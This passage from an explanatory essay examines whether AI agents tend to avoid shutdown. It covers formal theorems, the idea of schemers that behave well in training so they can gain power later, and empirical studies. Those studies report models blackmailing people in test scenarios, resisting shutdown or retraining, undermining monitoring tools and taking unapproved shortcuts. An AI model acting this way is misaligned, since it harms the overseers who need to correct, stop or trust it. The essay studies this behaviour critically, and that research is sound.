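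Turner replied that studying optimal agents was a reasonable simplification to start with. He added that if we can tell that an agent would achieve most goals better by avoiding shutdown, a superintelligent agent can too, even if it isn't optimal. He accepted that some conclusions about optimal agents don't carry over to real ones. For example, if some convoluted series of actions would give an agent godlike powers, taking them would be optimal for almost every goal, but a real agent would be unlikely to find them.

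This is a fair defence of conclusions about simple means such as staying on, whose value is easy to see. But it assumes the agent already has a goal, so it doesn't help answer the question of which goals networks learn. Turner agreed at the time that this question was important.

Turner later added a note to the exchange, saying that Ngo had been "very right" about optimal policies and that ignoring Ngo had made his own work much less useful. He still thinks we can learn something from the theorems about the utility functions that agents might use internally when they plan. To apply the theorems this way, we need to know what distribution of these utility functions training produces.

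### Procedures that can be redirected

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem relies on retargetability, their term for a property more general than optimality, so it covers many agents that aren't optimal. Suppose a decision procedure has a parameter, such as a utility function, that affects which outcome it chooses. The procedure is retargetable from a small set of outcomes to a larger one if, whenever the parameter makes the procedure favour the small set, we can rearrange the parameter to make it favour the larger set. As before, *n* distinct ways of doing this give odds of at least *n* to 1 in favour of the larger set.

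One example is a satisficer, an agent that picks at random among the options it considers good enough. Take the Pac-Man choice between death, a cherry and an apple, with the values 10, 5 and 0 assigned in all six possible ways. Suppose the player accepts any outcome worth at least 3. In two of the six cases death is worth 0, so the player accepts only the fruits and is certain to survive. In the other four, death and one of the fruits are both good enough, so it survives half the time. Its average chance of survival is

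(2 × 1 + 4 × 1/2) / 6 = 2/3.

The table compares this with other ways of choosing.

| What the player chooses | Cases favouring survival | Cases favouring death | Even cases | Average chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best outcome | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 |
| The worst outcome | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Any outcome worth 3 or more | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2/3 |
| Any outcome at all | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Always death | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

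The first four rows have the same average because none of these rules depends on an outcome's name, so each outcome comes up a third of the time over all six cases. With 99 ways to survive and one way to die, all four rules would average 99% survival. So building agents that settle for "good enough" doesn't by itself remove the bias.

However, the average is a poor guide to how hard an agent would try to survive. A player that chooses the best outcome will accept some risk or sacrifice to avoid death in four of the six cases. The satisficer has a reason to avoid death in only two, and a player that picks any outcome at all has no reason to avoid it in any of the six.

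The satisficer in this example is also very competent, since it chooses a final outcome at random and then achieves it. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination, which is very different from turning the steering wheel at random. A Pac-Man player that pressed buttons at random would soon be caught by a ghost. A satisficer that took the first acceptable plan it found would favour whatever was easiest to find, and being switched off is often very easy.

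### What counts as a parameter

Turner and Tadepalli count almost anything that we can rearrange as a parameter, such as the agent's utility function, the reward function used in training, or just a number. In one of their examples, the parameter is a number from 1 to 6, and the player dies if it is 1 and survives otherwise. Five of the six values lead to survival, but only because the example assigns death to a single number. If the player survived only on a 6, five values would lead to death.

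Counting settings doesn't give us a probability unless we also know how likely developers are to choose each one. Developers choose reward functions to get a system that does something in particular, and the theorem doesn't imply that they choose evenly among the rearrangements. Turner and Tadepalli write that their results don't prove that we will build AI agents that seek power over the world.

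Changing the rewards may also fail to change what a trained system does. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a temple. DQN, a reinforcement learning algorithm, isn't good enough at exploring to learn to leave the first room, whatever rewards it gets for collecting items. It therefore isn't retargetable towards the other rooms, even though they contain most of the possible outcomes. An algorithm that can explore a few more rooms may be retargetable, because swapping the rewards for a key and a sword can make it fetch the sword. Turner and Tadepalli suspect that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable, since an algorithm is more useful if it can train a system for many different tasks.

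Some outcomes may remain much harder to learn than others. Turner imagines an environment with a trillion actions, only two of which lead to a certain outcome. If the system tries a million random actions during training, it has about a 1 in 500,000 chance of trying either of the two. So it will almost never learn to bring about that outcome, even if the reward function rewards only that outcome.

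Turner also points out that a utility function can't redirect a system that learns by imitation, because the system copies the behaviour it is trained on. This is relevant to language models, which first learn to predict text that people wrote.

### Goals that fit what happened in training

Krakovna and Kramar assume that an agent learns a goal drawn at random from those consistent with what it did in training. This "training-compatible goal set" contains every reward function for which the trained agent's action in each training state is the best one. They then place the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or do something else.

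The proof relies on training not constraining the rewards of states the agent has never visited. If a compatible goal favours shutdown, swapping its reward for "off" with its reward for a new state the agent can keep returning to produces another goal compatible with training. This new goal favours staying on, as long as rewards are never negative and the agent is patient enough. If there are *n* such states, at least *n* out of every *n* + 1 compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown.

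The true figure can be much higher, because in this model the agent collects the reward for "off" only once. Suppose the coffee robot trained in one building and is now in another, where it can shut down or go straight to one of three rooms and stay there. Let the rewards be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, with a discount rate of 0.9. Staying in a room is worth

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10

times as much as visiting it once. The robot therefore shuts down only if the reward for "off" is more than ten times the reward for the best room, which has a probability of 1 in 4,000. If "off" kept paying too, as in the model of Turner and colleagues, the probability would be 1 in 4.

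The result also depends heavily on the ban on negative rewards. If rewards range from −1 to 1, all three rooms may give negative rewards, and shutting down avoids a long series of them. Shutdown is then best about 13% of the time. Counting permutations doesn't solve this problem, because if all four rewards lie between −0.8 and −0.5, the robot prefers to shut down however we rearrange them.

Krakovna and Kramar list the ban on negative rewards among their simplifying assumptions and would like to see research on how likely the assumptions are to hold. They also assume that the agent learns a goal at all, that it cares enough about the future, that there are finitely many states and actions, and that it can't get back to any training state from the new situation. The "off" state must also be new, because if the robot had experienced shutdown during training, we couldn't freely swap the reward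 assigned to it.

The assumption of a random draw is the hardest to accept, because it gives each new state its own reward, unrelated to anything the agent has learned. The CoinRun agent instead ran to the end of levels it had never seen, just as it had in training. "Get the coin" and "get to the end" both fitted its training, and both also apply to new levels. Training left some doubt about the agent's goal, but far less than if its values for all the new states were drawn at random.

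The same could be true of shutdown. If the coffee robot learned to care only about serving coffee, it will try to stay on in the new building, but if it learned to care much more about obeying its operator, it will shut down when told to. Counting the new rooms doesn't help us predict what either robot will do.

Thorstad expects systems to learn the wrong goals less often as they become more capable and train on a wider range of situations. He discusses an agent that learned to open chests with keys but collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. He thinks a language model is much less likely to make this mistake, since any current language model could explain why it is a mistake.

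But a system that can explain what is wrong with an action may still take it. In a test scenario from the AI company Anthropic, a model wrote that using a man's affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail". It decided to use the affair anyway, because being decommissioned would prevent it from achieving its goal.

### How trained values carry over to new situations

That example comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), in which Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes behaved this way in fictional scenarios, and how to stop it. They considered whether training had accidentally encouraged the behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training. That training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat and hadn't taught the models how to behave when they could use tools and act for themselves.

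The models therefore fell back on what they had learned from predicting text. They treated the scenario as the beginning of a dramatic story and acted the way AIs in such stories typically act. As evidence for this explanation, Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

They then tried several kinds of additional training on Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour in three tests in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

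| Additional training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with more ethical reasoning | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as many of the examples with reasoning | About 1% |
| Good advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | About 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without a final rewrite to fit Anthropic's principles | 19% |

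The advice conversations worked as well as the largest set of test-like examples, with about 1/28 as much text, even though they were very unlike the tests. In the conversations, a person faced the dilemma, not the AI, and the model only had to talk. If the model's values in new situations were unrelated to its training, as they are in Krakovna and Kramar's random draw, training on these conversations would not have changed the test results.

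The reasons for behaving well seem to have carried over more than the behaviour itself, since training on good behaviour without much reasoning helped only a little. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the principles in Claude's "constitution" and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. In one experiment this reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a smaller model trained on documents of this kind, the improvement persisted after reinforcement learning.

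Training can also determine behaviour in some situations and leave it unsettled in others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like the tests and almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model trained with the broader methods. Training's effect can reverse partway through. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) reports that the language model OLMo-3 produced more outputs suggesting convergent means early in reinforcement learning than before it began, but fewer by the end.

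These experiments are strong evidence against treating a model's values in each new situation as an independent draw. They are weaker evidence about the model's final goals, because they measure behaviour, and systems with different goals can behave alike. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they haven't tested, and that their methods may work less well on more capable models.

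The differences between training and a random draw may also increase the risk. If a model learns how an AI behaves from stories in which AIs fight for survival, it may resist shutdown more often than an agent with a random goal would.

### Does training leave the goal free?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue on their book's website that training leaves an AI's goal largely open. They imagine an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might come to like smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, and each of these preferences could lead it to paint the barn. They conclude that we can't tell what the AI would pursue if it became much smarter.

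This shows that many goals can fit the same training, but not that they are all equally likely. The suggested preferences are also a very limited selection from all utility functions, since they all concern things that were present while the AI was painting. A goal that gives an unrelated value to every arrangement of atoms could fit the same behaviour, but it is hard to see how training would produce it.

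*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an online essay, combines these considerations by treating training as something like Bayesian updating. We start with a probability for each possible motive and adjust it according to how well that motive does in training. Several motives could do equally well, and then which one is most likely depends on the probabilities we started with. For example, a system might want reward for its own sake, it might want long-term power and behave well so that developers will deploy it, or it might have a patchwork of habits that together earn high reward.

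Suppose the starting odds are 90 to 9 to 1 that a system has the motive its developers intended, wants reward, or wants long-term power. If all three motives earn the same reward, training leaves the odds unchanged. If the reward is flawed and training favours the two unwanted motives ten times as strongly as the intended one, the odds become 90 to 90 to 10. The intended motive then has a probability of about 47%, and the desire for long-term power about 5%. This calculation requires estimates of the starting odds and of how strongly training favours each motive, which we can't get by counting possible goals.

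The essay argues that the starting point still strongly influences current language models. Many finish reinforcement learning without exploiting flaws in their rewards because they never happen to try. The theory in Anthropic's *Persona selection model* may help explain what that starting point is like. To predict text well, a model must be able to write realistic dialogue between people, which Anthropic thinks helps explain why training tends to produce human-like AIs. If so, many of the motives available at the start of reinforcement learning will resemble human ones, though these would include greed and ambition.

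Ngo has argued that training could favour power-seeking even if random goals don't. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a schemer, a system that behaves well in training so that it can gain power later. Its good behaviour earns high reward, which reinforces the goals behind that behaviour. Such goals could therefore survive training. But a system that sincerely wants to do what people ask can earn high reward too, so we need a further reason to expect training to produce the schemer.

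A random draw may be a better model of how a schemer gets its ultimate goal. That goal makes little difference to the schemer's behaviour in training, so training does little to determine it. But we have already assumed that the goal makes power worth pursuing, so even if every schemer sought power, we could conclude nothing about how many goals in general favour seeking it.

The behavioral selection model also leaves out some things that could change a system's motives. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up by the same author, identifies the AI's own reflection and deliberation as the most important omission. The order of events in training may matter too, because a system caught exploiting a flaw early on might never try a subtler version that would have earned more reward.

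Developers may be able to distinguish some of the motives that fit training equally well. The original essay suggests credibly offering an AI a high reward for doing something harmful. A system that wants only reward should accept, while one that wants influence after training should refuse, because accepting would prompt the developers to change it. But a system with the motive its developers intended would presumably refuse too.

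## Experiments that vary the goal and watch the behaviour

If very different goals favour the same means, an agent's behaviour should stay much the same when we change its goal and nothing else. In a simulation, researchers can test this directly by drawing goals at random. With language models, they can change only the assigned task, and the model may also have other goals from training.

### Random rewards in a maze

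In *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions* (2022), Edouard Harris and Simon Suo placed simulated agents in a 31-cell maze, drew their rewards independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and calculated the POWER of each position. For a single agent that gives almost no weight to rewards beyond its next step, POWER is highest at junctions, where it can reach the most cells immediately. For a patient agent, POWER is highest near the middle of the maze.

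They then added a second agent. The first agent represented a human and learned the best policy for each goal as if no AI existed. The second represented a powerful AI and learned the best response to the human's fixed policy. The two agents' goals were unrelated, but positions that were good for one tended to be bad for the other. Across the 961 possible arrangements of the two agents, the correlation between their POWER was −0.54 for impatient agents (γ = 0.1) and −0.32 for patient ones (γ = 0.99).

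At first the agents could pass through each other. When Harris and Suo stopped them from sharing a cell, the correlation became −0.45 for both impatient and patient agents. Impatient agents now had a common interest in staying apart, which made the conflict milder. A patient AI had the most POWER where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor, which made the conflict worse.

The agents conflict less when their goals are more alike. On a smaller grid of nine cells, the correlation between the agents' POWER rose from about −0.5 with unrelated goals to 1 with identical ones. The POWER correlation reached zero when the correlation between their goals was about 0.2.

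Agents with unrelated goals conflict here, even though neither can block the other, because each agent's reward depends on both agents' positions. If each reward depended only on that agent's own position, the correlation would be exactly zero. The human also never gets to adapt to the AI. These choices make the simulation weak evidence for Turner and colleagues' open conjecture that seeking POWER tends to disempower others. The simulation also measures how useful positions are rather than how often agents go to them.

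### Language models that have to decide about themselves

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the newest figures for language models, from tests of 15 models in 142 scenarios, with 6,944 episodes in all. In each episode, a simulated person asks the model to make a decision about itself, such as whether to accept shutdown, retraining or the loss of some access. The model may play a coding assistant or a hospital pharmacy's software agent. In every scenario, the best outcome for the person leaves the model worse off.

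Zhang and colleagues counted any protest, delay or obstruction as self-preservation, and found it in 26.4% of episodes. In 70% of those cases, or about 18% of all episodes, the person never got the outcome they needed. The rate for individual models ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The definition is broad enough to include handing the decision back to the person, which can be reasonable. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a rate of 61%, but it did this in 43% of its cases.

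All the models had the same assigned goals, so differences between goals can't explain the range from 4% to 64%. Something the models acquired in training must account for much of it.

For a few decisions, Zhang and colleagues also varied who or what would be harmed. The table shows the share of episodes in which the model acted against the change or undermined the work.

| The agent's job | One condition | The comparison |
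|---|---|---|
| Help build a monitoring tool | It will monitor the agent: 21% | It will monitor another agent or an employee: 7% |
| Take a knowledge test | A high score leads to the agent's deletion: 24% | The score has no such consequence: 5% |
| Carry out a cost cut | The cut removes the agent: 51% | The cut removes an ordinary tool: 64% |
| Uninstall itself and delete its memory | Nobody else needs the memory: 10% | The memory holds a clinic's only copy of its notes: 54% |

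In the first two rows, the job is the same in both conditions, so the higher rates are evidence that models sometimes act to protect themselves. In the last two rows, models resisted at least as much when something else was at stake. Most of the 54% seems to come from concern for the clinic, though on its own the figure could be mistaken for evidence of a survival drive.

The agent also blocked the outcome less often when the consequences were milder, in 12% of episodes when it faced restrictions compared with 24% when it faced permanent deletion. Models resisted most often, in 69% of episodes, when asked to give up access or computing power. Their resistance to shutdown requests ranked near the middle. One would expect this ordering if models valued resources, but an agent may also need its access to do its job.

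### The same interruption in different tasks

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, came closer to changing the goal while keeping the rest fixed. They took records of 150 tasks and work sessions, inserted one of six stop requests at ten points in each, and recorded what seven models did next, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check whether a request came from an authorised operator.

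The models did not stop when told to in 0.8% of tests on fixing software bugs, 3.6% of tests on command-line tasks, and 1.4% of tests on recorded sessions with developers. Every unfinished task gives an agent the same reason to carry on as Omohundro's chess robot had. Models acting on that reason alone would have resisted nearly every time, so something else, such as training to follow instructions, usually outweighed it.

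The rates also varied with the task. Qwen 3.8 27B resisted in 0.9% of the bug-fixing tests and 11.7% of the command-line tests. This difference doesn't show that command-line goals give more reason to resist, because the model described the request as suspicious in 38.6% of the cases of non-compliance on command-line tasks, and most of these cases came from Qwen.

Models can resist stop requests much more often when they cannot check who is asking. Biyani and colleagues removed the means of checking in a smaller set of runs, with 300 responses per model for each of two kinds of task. On command-line tasks, Qwen's rate of resistance rose to 47.5%, and Fable 5's rose from zero to 23%. Some models that readily obeyed real requests also obeyed unauthorised ones. When the researchers planted unauthorised stop requests in files and query results, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Qwen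 in none. A low rate of resistance may therefore mean that a model respects its operators, or just that it obeys any instruction it reads.

### Removing the usefulness of a means

If models resist shutdown or take resources because doing so helps with their task, they should stop when it no longer helps. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested this with ten models and seven office-style tasks, such as dealing with a budget shortfall or submitting analyses before a machine closed down. Each task had an official route and a shortcut, such as using resources without approval or avoiding a shutdown. They ran eight versions of each task three times per model, and the models took the shortcut in 86 of the 1,680 runs (5.1%).

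| Version of the task | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |

The last two rows are the cleanest comparison because they differ only in how useful the shortcut is. The fall from 17 to 1 is good evidence that models sometimes choose a means because it helps. Telling the models that the task was critically important did not change the rate.

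The evidence that this holds across goals is weaker. Three of the seven tasks accounted for 73 of the 86 cases, a rate of about 10% in those tasks and 1.4% in the other four. But each task had its own shortcut, so the goal and the opportunity changed together. To separate their effects, an experiment would have to offer the same shortcut to agents with different goals.

### Four explanations of resistance

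Researchers disagree about why language models resist when they do. Each of the main explanations suggests a different comparison.

| Why the model might resist | What to change |
|---|---|
| It reasons that it must keep running to complete its task | Interrupt it after the task instead of before |
| Its instructions conflict and it can't tell which comes first | State which instruction has priority |
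| Training gave it a habit of finishing whatever it starts | Make finishing pointless, by cancelling the task |
| It imitates how people or fictional AIs behave | Keep the facts the same and change the story around them |

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* covers the first two comparisons. In an experiment adapted from one by Palisade Research, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems when it learned that requesting the next one would shut it down. It made the request at once in 7% of 1,000 episodes. When the instructions included an advance request to allow a shutdown, compliance rose to 84%. When they also gave this priority over the maths and explained how to comply, compliance rose to 100%, even if the model expected to be wiped and replaced.

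With the original, unclear instructions, Gemini also complied every time if the shutdown came after it had submitted its answers. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did the same in 500 runs each. The team concluded that the unclear instructions explained the resistance better than a survival drive did, but it didn't rule out a mild preference for survival.

A commenter objected that the model could still be reasoning that it needs to stay on to do its task, but giving explicit instructions more weight. Another participant distinguished a narrow kind of convergence, in which a model avoids shutdown because it would interrupt the current task, from a general kind, in which training leads a model to preserve itself whatever it is doing. The first commenter saw no real difference, since a model that reasons further will conclude that staying on helps with many more tasks.

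The commenter is right that clear instructions can't separate ambiguity from means-end reasoning, because both explanations predict higher compliance. The shutdown after the task is more informative, because a model that valued its own survival would still have had a reason to resist, while a model that cared only about the maths wouldn't. The result counts against a strong general drive in these three models and is what we would expect from the narrow kind of convergence.

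Clear instructions don't always stop models from resisting shutdown. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses a study by Schlatter and colleagues in which the three most capable of thirteen models resisted 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when it was told that the instruction took priority over all others. Thorstad adds that nothing in the task could have caused serious harm, so the study is weak evidence about how a model would behave if the stakes were catastrophic.

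The tests by Biyani and colleagues provide some evidence that non-compliance with requests to stop is not purely a habit of finishing tasks. Such a habit should have persisted when the request said the task had been cancelled, but non-compliance was lowest with that request on all three kinds of task. In the developer sessions, for instance, it was 0.3%, compared with 2.7% for a plain request to stop. However, the messages also differed in other ways, and an emergency halt ordered by a human overseer produced a rate almost as low, at 0.4%, so the cancellation itself may not explain the difference.

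The timing is somewhat more consistent with a wish to finish. On bug-fixing tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose from 1.6% near the start of the record to 6.1% near the end, and models more often gave being nearly finished as their reason. But Qwen's rate on command-line tasks fell from 21.6% to 2.9% as it questioned the requests less often, so a single explanation is unlikely to cover both trends.

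Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 23 models whether a company should replace its AI system with a slightly better one. Each model considered 1,000 scenarios twice, once as the current system and once as the replacement. In more than 40% of scenarios, 13 of the models argued for keeping the current system when they were in its role and for replacing it when they were in the replacement's role. Random answers would give this pattern in 25% of scenarios. Across all the models, the rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4.

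Migliarini and colleagues treat this inconsistency as evidence of self-preservation. But the models had no unfinished task to protect, and they may have been arguing for whichever side they had been assigned. Giving them the role of someone who sells ordinary software would test this. If the bias were just as large, it would have little to do with survival. A low score can also be misleading, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 often agreed to be replaced by systems with worse results.

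Fortune (2026) reported on research at the University of California which found that models also protect other models. The research suggested that models might be copying the way people protect those they care about. Such behaviour could appear even when it did not serve the model's own goal.

Dramatic scenarios make imitation especially difficult to rule out. In Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", which tested 16 models in fictional companies, a threat of replacement and a conflict between the model's goal and the company's could each be enough to produce harmful behaviour. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) points out that a model could preserve its goal in these scenarios only by doing harm. A model might have been treating the scenario as a puzzle to solve, or continuing the story in the obvious way. Zhang and colleagues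 note that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it said the situation was a test.

Behaviour can also change a great deal while the assigned goals stay the same. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* tested OLMo-3 on the same 76 items from the InstrumentalEval benchmark at 16 stages of training. The share of answers that suggested convergent means rose from 25.0% to 46.1%, then fell to 11.8%. Of the 19 items that produced such answers at first, only six still did at the end. These rates are rough, because the two AI models that judged the answers agreed only 69% of the time on average. Still, the rise and fall shows that the assigned goals alone did not determine which means the model suggested.

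### Assigned goals are not a random sample

People wrote or chose every goal given to the language models in these tests, so the goals are not a sample from all utility functions. Running more tests on goals chosen this way doesn't fix the sampling problem. The 63,000 tests by Biyani and colleagues cover 150 tasks and sessions, all of them computer work that somebody wanted done. Nearly all of these tasks give an agent a reason to keep running until it has finished, whereas a random draw would include goals that rank being off above everything else.

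The tests can still show whether models notice that a means is useful, whether they act on it, and which instructions stop them. The tests can also reveal motives that the assigned goal doesn't explain, and random goals would be useful for this.

Suppose researchers gave a model a randomly ordered list of ten possible endings, one of which was "off", and told it to bring about the highest-ranked ending it could. A model that followed this instruction exactly would avoid "off" 90% of the time. That figure would not be evidence about the model's own motives, because it follows from the length of the list. But if the model avoided "off" 97% of the time, it would be refusing to shut down in seven of every ten cases where "off" was ranked first.
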